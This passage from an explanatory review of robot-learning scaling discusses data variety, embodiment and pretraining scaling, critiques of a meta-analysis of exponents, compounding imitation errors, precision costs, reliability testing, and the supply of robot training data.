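*Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation. Success at stacking cups levelled off as more demonstrations were added in a fixed set of scenes. But with the total held at 1,000 demonstrations, success kept rising as the number of scenes increased from 10 to 1,000 (one demonstration per scene).

### Choosing which kind of variety to collect

A team collecting varied demonstrations has to decide what to vary. It could change the lighting, the table or the camera position, and each change takes time to set up. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate how much each kind of variation would help before collecting the data. It considered eight kinds: table texture, lighting, camera position, distracting objects, background, table height, object position and the robot's starting position.

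The method starts with a modest dataset in which each demonstration varies one of these factors. To assess lighting, for example, the team removes all the demonstrations with unusual lighting, adds them back in steps, and trains and tests a policy at each step. About four steps are usually enough to fit a curve:

predicted success = 1 − a × (n + m)^b, with b below zero

Here n is the number of lighting demonstrations, m is the number of all other demonstrations, and a and b are fitted constants. The team extends the curve to predict how much success would rise with, for example, 100 more lighting demonstrations. It repeats this for the other factors and collects more demonstrations for those with the largest predicted gains. To save work, Zha and colleagues usually assessed the factors in pairs.

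This differs from collecting more data wherever the robot currently does worst, because extra demonstrations may barely improve its performance there. In five simulated tasks, 100 additional demonstrations gave an average success rate of 67% when chosen with the curves, 59% when chosen for the weakest factor, and 55% when split equally. But in a pick-and-place task where all the factors mattered about equally, spreading the demonstrations across factors worked better than concentrating them.

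On real robots, the method beat the alternatives by as much as 26 percentage points. For putting a mouse in a drawer, a curve fitted to results from 0 to 60 demonstrations predicted the results at 80 and 160 almost exactly. Some of that agreement must be luck, however, because each policy had only about 15 trials, and at a true success rate of 60%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 13 points. The simulated results are more reliable because they used roughly 4,000 trials per policy. Zha and colleagues found that predictions became less accurate for larger budgets.

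Robot trials take the most resources. As a substitute, the team measured how closely the network's internal representation of each new scene resembled its representation of the nearest training scene. Curves fitted to this similarity guided data collection nearly as well as curves fitted to trial results, and fitting them required no robot trials.

### More robot bodies

Variety can also come from the robots' bodies. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a policy trained on many bodies can control one it wasn't trained on. Nobody could build enough real robots for this test, so they generated 1,012 simulated ones: 348 humanoids, 332 four-legged robots and 332 six-legged robots. The bodies differed in size, leg proportions, range of joint movement and number of knees per leg (zero to three).

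The team first trained a separate expert policy for each body by reinforcement learning, which took more than 2 trillion simulated steps in total. It then trained a single policy to imitate the experts, with a description of each robot's joints as input, and tested that policy on the one-fifth of bodies it had held back.

Training on more robot bodies improved walking on unfamiliar ones. Performance levelled off at around 100 bodies for four- and six-legged robots, but was still rising for humanoids when all the available bodies were used. Adding recordings from the same few bodies helped much less than adding bodies. When Ai and colleagues used only 5% of the bodies, quadrupling the recordings brought the policy close to its best performance, and further recordings added almost nothing.

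The final policy also controlled two real robots without further training, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and, less well, the humanoid Unitree H1. Neither was in the training set, but both closely resembled the training robots, whose dimensions the team had based partly on these two models. The experiment covered only walking on flat ground in simulation, without cameras, and measured reward (a mixture of following speed commands and moving smoothly) rather than task success. The team did not fit an exponent, so "embodiment scaling law" describes only a trend, and it is still unknown whether that trend holds for arms and hands handling objects.

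### More hours of pretraining

Wu and colleagues, at the robotics company Robbyant, tested the effect of pretraining on many skills at once. They built LingBot-VLA, a vision-language-action model pretrained on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation with nine types of two-armed robot. They also pretrained versions on 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested them on 25 tasks with three types of robot. With more pretraining, the success rate and the share of subtasks completed both rose, and the trend was similar on all three robots.

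The team concluded that performance showed no sign of saturation at 20,000 hours. However, the amount of data increased less than sevenfold, and the team published no fitted formula, so the result suggests that performance improves with more data but does not establish how fast. The design also does not separate volume from variety, because a larger share of the dataset presumably contains more kinds of action as well as more hours. The robot tests that accompanied GEN-0 and Xiaomi's model have the same limitation.

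On the full benchmark of 100 tasks and four types of robot, the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded in 17% of attempts and completed 35% of the subtasks. π0.5, the strongest competitor, succeeded in 13%. The models were post-trained on 130 demonstrations of each task and tested on the same specified objects in new positions. Many of the tasks were still at the bottom of the S-shape, where the success rate is a poor measure of how fast a policy is improving.

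### Whether robots improve faster than language models

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, tried to find the typical exponent for the whole field. They screened 327 papers on robot foundation models and on language models used in robotics. About 13% of the papers contained some kind of scaling study, often just a small table of success rates at a few amounts of data. Sartor and Thompson converted success into failure rates and, wherever a study had at least three points, fitted

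failure rate = (A / D)^α + E

with equivalent formulas for model size and computing power. They fitted every study separately and then averaged the exponents, so that differences in difficulty between studies would not distort a single curve.

| Resource | Number of fits | Mean exponent | Median exponent | Language exponent (Kaplan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.095 |
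| Model size | 34 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.076 |
| Computing power | 24 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.050 |

At the median exponents, halving the failure rate takes about 24 times the data, 56 times the parameters or 736 times the computing power. For language models, halving the loss would take roughly 1,500 times the data. Sartor and Thompson concluded that performance improves notably faster on robot tasks than on language tasks, and that more data and computing power would probably bring large gains.

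The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the robot exponents describe failed attempts and the language exponents describe prediction error. The two can differ widely even within one experiment. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of environment-object pairs, the squared error of the predicted movements fell with an exponent of 0.32 on both tasks, while the same policies' gap to a perfect score fell with exponents about twice as large, 0.58 and 0.68.

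The formulas also differ. Kaplan and colleagues left out the floor, E, that Sartor and Thompson included, and this makes the language exponents look smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor and obtained exponents of about 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size. By those figures, language models improve at least as fast as robot models in the average study.

Many of the robot fits are also weak. The formula has three adjustable constants, so it can pass exactly through any three points that fall with diminishing returns. This undermines the comparison with straight lines, which have only two constants and explained a median of 60% of the variation in the data studies, against 93% for the power laws. In most of the data fits, the floor is below zero. One fit has an exponent of 0.10 and a floor of −54 percentage points, which implies that the robot's failure rate would become negative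 with enough data. A different floor would have given a different exponent.

The choice of studies probably makes progress look more dependable than it is. Researchers tend to publish scaling tests that make their method look good, and Sartor and Thompson acknowledge that tasks with no successes often go unreported. They also kept only exponents between 0 and 1, which covered 87% of the fits. This removed some extremely steep curves, but also every case where performance got worse with more data. The remaining fits are not independent, since all the data studies came from about 20 papers and all 24 fits for computing power came from a single paper, so the published confidence intervals are too narrow.

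Low starting success rates also make scaling results harder to interpret. In the 20-movement example above, the failure rate of each movement always falls with an exponent of 0.3. But an exponent calculated from the failure rate of the whole task, over a tenfold increase in data, can be anything from 0.01 to 0.26, depending on how good the policy was at the start. In the typical study that Sartor and Thompson collected, the largest dataset was only ten times the smallest. They also counted 18 data studies in which the smallest version always failed and a larger one succeeded. They described this as the emergence of new capabilities, but steady improvement in each movement would produce the same pattern.

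In the meta-analysis, the mean exponent for data was 0.39 on tasks that resembled the training data and 0.16 on unfamiliar ones. If these exponents hold, ten times the data removes 59% of the failures above the floor on familiar tasks and 30% on unfamiliar ones. The groups contain only 15 and 27 fits from different studies, but the difference is consistent with the controlled experiments, in which more data from familiar settings did little to improve performance in unfamiliar ones.

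### What a planner can predict

A company with a robot that already does one task can use these results to estimate how much more data it needs for new locations. Suppose it has followed the recipe of Lin and colleagues in 32 environments and wants to halve the remaining gap to a perfect score. Their exponents for environment-object pairs imply that it would need 2.8 to 3.3 times as many environments, or roughly 90 to 105 in total. At 50 demonstrations each, that is about 5,000 demonstrations, only a few days' work for four people. The estimate is reasonable because it extends the measured range only about threefold. However, it applies to the partial score, and the success rate can be lower. The pouring policy that scored 0.92 succeeded in 85% of attempts, with rates ranging from 40% in one environment to 100% in others.

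The same calculation would not work for a task the company has never tried. Pouring and mouse arrangement are both short tabletop tasks, learned by the same kind of network from the same kind of recordings, but doubling the number of environments cut the gap by 44% in one and 28% in the other, and nobody could have predicted either figure from the other task. Nor can anyone estimate when the robot will be able to fold a shirt from the effect of adding rooms to a pouring dataset, because each policy in that study learned only one task.

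A planner also cannot assume that another laboratory's curve will apply to a different robot. Wu and colleagues tested LingBot-VLA on four types of robot, all of which had contributed to its pretraining data. GR00T N1.6, a model from the chip company Nvidia, succeeded in 14% of attempts on the one robot that featured heavily in its pretraining and in 3% to 6% on the other three, though it received the same post-training on all four. A team with a new robot therefore has to measure its own curve, for instance with the method of Zha and colleagues, which required training about a dozen policies for five kinds of variation.

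## Why precision and reliability are harder to scale than average success

Most of the robots in the experiments above fail at least one attempt in ten, while warehouses and factories often need a success rate of 99% or more. Closing that gap is hard because the robot has to fail far less often at each step, and its developer has to run far more trials to verify the higher success rate.

### How failures add up over a task

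In the earlier example of a 20-step task with independent failures, a robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 0.99^20, or about 82%, of its attempts. To complete 99% of them, it needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/20), or about 99.95%, at each step. The failure rate per step has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. If ten times the data halves the failure rate of each step, as that example assumed, this reduction takes about 20,000 times as much data.

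A robot that can recover from mistakes doesn't need each step to be as reliable. If it notices every failed step and can try again once, with the same 1% chance of failing, it completes the task 99.8% of the time. But some failures, such as spilling a cup of coffee, can't be undone. If half of the failed steps are like this, the success rate with retries is only about 90%. Retries also take time. *RaC* (2025) describes a training method in which operators show a robot how to return to a familiar position before trying again, and presents this as accepting longer attempts in exchange for fewer errors.

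The calculation changes when failures share a cause. Suppose that glare blinds the camera in 2% of attempts and makes each step fail half the time, while all other attempts go perfectly. The average failure rate per step is still 1%, but the robot now completes 98% of its attempts, because the failures are concentrated in a few attempts. Retrying barely helps while the glare remains, and more demonstrations recorded in good light would not help much either. A developer therefore has to know why the robot fails as well as how often.

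### How small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

The steps of a real task also depend on one another. After a policy trained by imitation makes an error in one step, it is more likely to make errors in later steps. People who demonstrate a task well rarely misplace the gripper, so their recordings contain few examples of how to continue after misplacing it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed what determines how quickly these errors compound. If each step costs at most 1, the extra cost of using the policy instead of its teacher is limited by

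extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

where T is the number of steps and ε is the probability that the policy acts differently from the teacher in the situations that the policy itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher then takes over. When the teacher could put things right within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. When a mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the cost can grow with T². For 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the limit is 0.1 if u is 1, and 10 if u is 100.

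Validation loss does not measure this ε, because held-out demonstrations contain only situations the teacher reached. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to lower ε itself.

Compounding errors can be worse for robots than for language models. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens and can match its teacher's choice exactly, whereas a robot's joint angles are continuous and always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a continuous policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system where disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The learner has to imitate the teacher's corrections, but corrections that steady one system destabilise the other.

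This is a worst case for policies that respond smoothly to what they sense, add at most a fixed kind of random noise, and learn only from demonstrations. Most modern robot policies are more complicated. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, errors grew less when the policy generated its actions by removing noise, and less still when it carried out several predicted actions before checking its sensors again (action chunking). They also proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations keep the errors small.

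In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) attribute the success of action chunking, in which a robot commits to several actions at a time, partly to the delay between seeing and acting. In their account, the delay reduces compounding error and fits the delayed reactions of human demonstrators. On 90 simulated tasks, policies that made a new decision at every step, but based it on an image from several steps earlier, did at least as well as policies that used chunks. This result counts against the common explanation that chunking works because a robot making fewer decisions has fewer chances to drift. Changes to a policy's design can therefore make it more reliable without new data.

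### What a tighter tolerance costs

*The Curse of Precision*, published in July 2026, measured how many demonstrations a robot needs as the required accuracy increases. A simulated arm, with one camera on its wrist and another fixed in the scene, had to push a square peg into a hole, stack two slender blocks or roll a ball into a target area. The researchers varied the tolerance of each task, for example by giving the peg between 4 and 10 millimetres of clearance, and trained a separate policy for each combination of tolerance and number of demonstrations.

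At each tolerance, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent depended on the tolerance. For the peg, it was 0.72 at 10 millimetres and 0.19 at 4 millimetres. Halving the failure rate therefore takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations with the loose peg and 38 times as many with the tight one. The researchers then fitted the number of demonstrations, N, needed for a given success rate:

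log₂(N) = m / (P − c) + n

Here P is the tolerance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is a limit that the robot cannot reach with any amount of data. The published constants are consistent with one another if the logarithm has base 2. For the peg, c is 2.35 millimetres, and the formula gives these numbers:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
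| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 6 mm | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The last column is almost entirely extrapolated, since the listed training sets contain 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. This weakens the evidence for a fixed limit. At 50% success, where most of the required numbers of demonstrations lie within the tested range, an ordinary power law in the clearance fits about as well as the published formula. The power law predicts that 34,000 demonstrations would give 50% success at 2 millimetres, which is impossible under the published formula. The published formula fits clearly better at 70% and 90% success, but most of the required numbers there are extrapolated.

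Each point comes from a single training run, and the reported success rate is the average of the three best evaluations during that run, which probably makes it too high. Nobody has tested the relation on a physical robot.

The experiments that changed the set-up are more useful to an engineer. Removing the wrist camera raised the fitted limit from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, and varying the scenes less lowered it to 1.00. The original demonstrations came from a cautious program that realigned the peg at the entrance to the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres. A more direct program succeeded only about half the time, but training on its successful attempts lowered the limit to 1.27 millimetres. The researchers think the realigning movements made it unclear from an image what the arm should do next. Better sensors and clearer demonstrations may cost much less than collecting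 thousands of times more data.

### The number of trials needed to show reliability

Even a perfect test result leaves room for failures. If a robot's true failure rate is p, it will complete n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

After 20 successes in 20 trials, a failure rate of 13.9% is still possible. Confirming each additional nine in the success rate takes ten times as many trials. To give an idea of the time involved, *Physical AI* describes an automated test station, AutoEval, that ran about 850 attempts a day at opening and closing a drawer.

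| Success rate to show | Trials with no failure | Time at 850 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 8 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 3.5 days |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 5 weeks |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | about a year |

A single failure raises the required 3,000 trials to about 4,700. Strictly speaking, retraining the policy restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested a different policy. AutoEval began using its automatic scoring program once the program's accuracy exceeded 95%, but a program that misjudges even 1% of attempts cannot by itself establish a success rate of 99.9%. For self-driving cars, the failures that matter most are far rarer, so the same rule requires enormous test mileages.

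Most robot experiments are too small to compare even ordinary success rates. With ten trials of a task, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 trials of each. Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed for a comparison. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a method that established a difference in 18 trials, when simply counting successes would have taken 80. But partial scores do not reduce the number of trials needed to rule out a rare failure.

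The trials must also vary in the way the claim requires. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects were tested, so 300 attempts with the same three cups are weak evidence about a fourth cup.

### Reliability without more demonstrations

Two companies have reported large gains in reliability from methods other than collecting more demonstrations of each task. In April 2026, Generalist AI announced GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0. The company pretrained GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of human activity recorded with wearable devices, with no robot data, and then used about an hour of robot data for each task. It compared the two models on three tasks.

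| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Cutting the average failure rate from 36% to 1% is a major improvement, especially with so little robot data. The result does not show how much additional pretraining contributed, because GEN-1 also uses reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model. Generalist AI selected the tasks, measured the results itself and did not publish the number of trials. The company also acknowledged that GEN-1 did not reach 99% success on some other tasks, and that some jobs would need a higher rate.

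The company also showed GEN-1 working for long periods without human intervention. It folded 86 T-shirts, folded 200 boxes and packed more than 1,800 sets of blocks in a row. If these were independent trials without a failure, the 3/n rule would give upper limits of about 3.5%, 1.5% and 0.17% on the failure rates. Those limits do not hold if the company picked out its best runs. A run without intervention can also include failures, because a robot can fold a shirt badly and carry on. The announcement contains no success rates for new workplaces or unfamiliar versions of the objects.

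Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, took a different approach with π*0.6, a vision-language-action model that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained partly on its own attempts. The robot tries a task, and a person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. People then label each attempt as a success or failure, and a second network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. The training program uses these predictions to mark each action "positive" if it was better than expected and "negative" if it was worse. It trains π*0.6 on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is later put to work, this input is always "positive".

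This practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successful attempts per hour on two tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which the team scored on one of the hardest items, a button-up shirt. For box assembly, the team collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time, and most failures were from running out of time.

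The highest measured rate, 97%, came from a much narrower test. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt from a fixed starting position, chosen because the earlier policy often left the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts, without demonstrations or corrections, largely removed that mistake. The company also ran its robots for long periods, including 13 hours making espresso, but it measured all the results itself. People still had to label the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

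Practice produces data about situations in which the policy fails, which successful demonstrations usually lack. But learning this way slows as the robot improves, because failures become rarer. 600 attempts contain about 60 failures at 90% success but fewer than one on average at 99.9%, unless the team deliberately recreates difficult conditions, as it did with the T-shirt. Two rounds of practice are also too few to fit a curve, so these results do not show how much work another nine of reliability would take.

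### Which tasks robots perform outside the laboratory

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks and sorted the tasks into five stages. It dates from 10 February, before GEN-1, and general language models have since improved some results. Anthropic found that the strongest language models could already help a vision-language-action model with tasks it could not do alone.

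| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the laboratory | sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
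| Production deployment | picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |

Robots are mostly deployed on tasks that tolerate small errors. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without consequences, but an error that size would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Warehouse picking is the exception among handling tasks in being deployed, and there the operator can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm also calls a person when it cannot handle an item, so the operation as a whole can be more reliable than the robot. Rivière and Denain estimate that the success rate in such warehouses is above 99%, and possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists rather than published trials.

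A robot can successfully demonstrate a task, such as inserting a key, before it can do it well enough to be useful. The designer of a set of household robot challenges told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that inserting a key had seemed to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence solved the task with cameras and more demonstrations. Yet Rivière and Denain note that the company's robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts across these challenges, took about five times as long as a person to use a key, and had not been shown to open other locks.

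Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer to new objects, places and tasks, which most demonstrations do not test. Dyna Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers, and 99% of them met the quality standard, but towels are much more uniform than a household's laundry. Robots were also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, which Rivière and Denain consider a lesser obstacle. A robot working 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours of human work at a third of human speed, but only two at a tenth.

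Physical Intelligence provided some of the best evidence of transfer. Its robots tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though often not at the first attempt. Reliability across many homes is much harder to show than reliability in one. By the 3/n rule, a robot would have to tidy about 300 different homes without a failure to show that it can tidy 99% of homes.

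## Where robot training data comes from and how fast the supply grows

Most of the curves above have hours or numbers of recordings on the horizontal axis, so a developer can move along them only as fast as it obtains more recordings. Robot developers have to make most of these themselves, and the main methods differ in cost and in what they leave out.

### Four physical sources

Teleoperation gives the most complete record, because the images, joint positions and commands come from the robot itself and every recorded movement is one the robot can make. Its biggest drawback is expense, because every hour of data requires a robot and an operator. Potter says that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and that apparently only a fraction of the recordings are useful. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, teleoperated data tends to be repetitive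 because it comes from a narrow range of tasks and places.

Handheld and wearable devices let people record training data without a robot. With a Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI, a person works with a gripper in each hand while cameras film the scene. The data includes each gripper's path and how far it opens, which a robot with a similar gripper can copy. However, the person may reach in ways that the robot's arm cannot. Xiaomi collected its pretraining data this way, then used over 10,000 hours of recordings from various robots to adapt its model to real machines.

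Generalist AI uses wearable pincers that it calls "data hands" to record images and small hand movements, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Generalist says people wearing the pincers work faster and more fluently than teleoperators, who face delays, poor views and a lack of force feedback.

First-person video is easier still to collect, because a worker only has to wear a camera. But it doesn't include action data, so software has to estimate where the camera and hands were in each frame. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia project, used 20,854 hours of such video from 9,869 scenes. It represented each hand by 21 points and converted these into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 independent movements. The model received a placeholder instead of the data a robot would provide about the state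 of its own body. Another 50 hours of people and 4 hours of a robot doing the same 344 tabletop tasks helped connect human movements to the robot's.

Much raw video is unsuitable for training robots. *Open-HumanWAM* started with 104,289 hours of public recordings and kept 50,000, after removing passages in which the hands were out of view, the estimated movements jumped, or nobody was doing much. About 41,000 of the hours it kept came from *HumanNet* (2026), a collection of one million hours of first- and third-person video. *Open-HumanWAM* considered only about 90,000 of those million hours, so a dataset's total size can greatly exceed the amount that a particular robot project uses.

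Estimating hand movements from the video is also worth the effort. In one of the team's experiments, models trained on the same 1,000 hours of video controlled a simulated robot in unfamiliar scenes. The model that learned only to predict the video succeeded in 13% of attempts, while one that also learned hand movements for half of the video succeeded in 35%.

Deployed robots are the fourth source. They record their own sensors, commands and results while a customer pays for the work. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, gives the example of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. Over four years, its machines recorded 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages. Such data lacks variety, and when a machine fails, the recording does not show what the machine should have done instead.

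The table converts some of the largest datasets into years of continuous recording. It includes *DreamDojo* (2026), a world model trained on first-person video.

| Source | Dataset | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | LingBot-VLA | about 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Handheld grippers | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | over 100,000 | 11 |
| Wearable devices | Generalist, April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
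| First-person video | Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| First-person video | *DreamDojo* | 44,000 | 5.0 |
| First-person video | *Open-HumanWAM* | 50,000 | 5.7 |
| First-person video | Dyna Robotics | over 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Deployed robots | Ambi Robotics | about 193,000 | 22 |

Dyna Robotics describes its million hours as 170 years of experience because it counts only the hours that a person is awake.

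### The 100,000-year data gap

In the editorial, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

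The editorial cites a social-media post for the conversion and gives no reading speed, but typical figures lead to a similar result for text alone. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take about 89,000 years to read nonstop at 240 words a minute.

Reading time is an odd unit for comparing text with robot data, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the unit. Pearce and colleagues' experiments used 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens for each recorded moment. At ten moments a second, recording 15 trillion image tokens would take 88 years, while recording 15 trillion action tokens would take about 3,000 years. The first figure is surely too optimistic, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Nobody knows how many hours of manipulation contain as much useful information as an hour of reading.

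Goldberg's comparison also assumes that a robot needs as much physical experience as a language model needs text. Vision-language-action models have already learned much from text and images, so they may need much less than 100,000 years of data to learn to fold a towel. But a robot has to be far more reliable than a chatbot to be useful, which could increase the amount of data it needs.

The most contestable assumption in Goldberg's estimate is that only recordings combining video with a robot's motor commands count toward the one year. YouTube alone contains about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg argued that software could not recover finger and object movements from it precisely enough to train robots reliably. Human video has since proved useful even though estimates of those movements are noisy. When *Open-HumanWAM* added 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data, average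 success on 20 real tasks the model had not been trained on rose from 20% to 30.5%. That gain of about ten points took a dataset four times larger, so it does not show that an hour of human data is as useful as an hour of robot data. However, *Open-HumanWAM* also describes a HumanScale experiment in which pretraining on human video gave lower errors on robot recordings than pretraining on the same number of hours of robot data.

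### How long the gap would take to close

In November 2025, Generalist AI was collecting more than 10,000 hours a week. That is 520,000 hours a year, or about 59 years of continuous experience. At a constant rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take

100,000 / 59.4 ≈ 1,680 years

If the annual amount doubled every year, the total after n years would be

59.4 × (2^n − 1)

which reaches 100,000 after about 11 years. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how long the growth continues, and the early years contribute very little. More than half of the data would arrive in the eleventh year, when the company would need about 266,000 people each recording for 2,000 hours.

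Recording 100,000 years of data would be a huge but conceivable operation. Companies seldom publish what an hour of recording costs, but at an assumed $10 an hour, the total would be about $9 billion. This excludes filtering, storage and any use of robots, so teleoperation would cost much more.

Generalist's published totals do not yet show such a doubling. The company reported 270,000 hours in November 2025 and more than 500,000 in April 2026, which implies growth of a little over 10,000 hours a week. The true rate could be higher because the second figure is a minimum. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, gives no new total.

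The field's growth rate depends on which data a forecaster counts. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the largest dataset grew from the one year of data Goldberg described to Dyna's 114 years. But Dyna's data is all human video, while LingBot-VLA's teleoperated dataset is only about twice as long as Goldberg's. Almost all of the increase came from sources that do not require a robot. A single growth curve drawn through both kinds of data will overestimate how quickly robot recordings accumulate.

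Goldberg did not adjust the figure as these datasets appeared. The abstract for a November 2025 talk, published by MIT (2025), still described a 100,000-fold gap between the data for vision-language models and the data for robots. With Generalist's 270,000 hours included, the gap that month was about 3,200-fold.

### Whether data is still the limit

Generalist AI has said that robotics is "no longer limited by data". Its collection was much larger than earlier ones, and Xiaomi also had more data than it had the computing power to use in its scaling experiments. But whether data is the limit depends on how much computing power a company has. Generalist AI also reported that its training system could process 6.85 years of recordings a day, so a single pass through its 270,000 hours would take four and a half days. GEN-1.5 trained for more than eight months, long enough to process about 1,600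 years of recordings at the same speed. A company with that much computing power would soon have to repeat its data or find more.

A stronger reply to Goldberg is that robots already learn some new tasks from very little data after pretraining. GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts on ten short tasks when given a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds as input, with no further training. With five minutes of data per task and ten training steps, it succeeded in 83%. The tasks are simple and the success rates modest, but the company that pretrained the model had reported tens of years of data rather than thousands.

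Many researchers also object to measuring the supply in hours, because they think the variety of the data matters more than its length. The Open-HumanWAM team tested this by dividing a 5,000-hour collection of first-person video into subsets in two ways. In one series, the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours, from 62 tasks and 222 scenes at 100 hours. In the other, every subset included all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. The team pretrained a model on each subset, gave all the models the same robot training, and tested them in simulation.

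In unfamiliar scenes, a tenfold increase in hours raised success by 4.7 percentage points more when variety also grew than when only hours grew. The team concluded from this that variety should expand along with duration. However, both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper line must start lower. The difference in slopes implies that success was about 8 points higher with 100 varied hours than with 100 narrow ones.

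Additional hours still helped when variety stayed the same. When both grew, success in unfamiliar scenes rose by about 16 points per tenfold increase, and roughly two-thirds of that gain remained without new tasks or scenes. Even 100 hours spread over 2,288 tasks is only 2.6 minutes per task, so the smaller subsets may have been well short of the roughly 50 demonstrations per setting at which Lin and colleagues found that repetition stopped helping. It is therefore hard to say in general whether variety or hours matters more. A developer with a few minutes from each of thousands of kitchens can gain from longer recordings, while one with thousands of hours from the same kitchen probably needs data from other kitchens.

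Physical Intelligence reports that its π0.5 model followed instructions less often when varied data was removed from its training. The robot followed instructions in 86% of cases with the full training data, 74% without recordings from other kinds of robot, and 66% without recordings from robots in many other homes. These tests reduced the hours of data as well as its variety, so they cannot separate the two effects as cleanly as the Open-HumanWAM experiment.

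### Data without touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, objects more to what the data contains than to how much of it there is. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies cannot teach robots human dexterity from video because video does not record touch. People rely on thousands of touch sensors in each hand. He described an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times longer than usual to light a match. He also argued that machine learning succeeded with speech and images only after engineers had worked out how to capture and prepare the right signals, and that nobody has done this for touch.

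The physical part of this argument is sound. Two grips can look identical but apply very different forces, and the hand often blocks the camera's view of the point of contact. Goldberg makes a related point in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview about the difficulty of capturing friction and touch. Dong and colleagues' models learned to predict hands from video much better than the objects they held, which is also consistent with this argument.

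But robots have learned some delicate tasks without touch data. Zheng and colleagues trained their robot to separate one card from a tight stack, unscrew a bottle cap, and move liquid between tubes with a syringe. The policy received camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings. Pretraining on human video and then training on the small set of matched human and robot recordings raised the average success rate across five such tasks by 54% over a model without pretraining. Dyna Robotics reports that its model could twist open a bottle cap with two five-fingered hands after 13 minutes of additional data.

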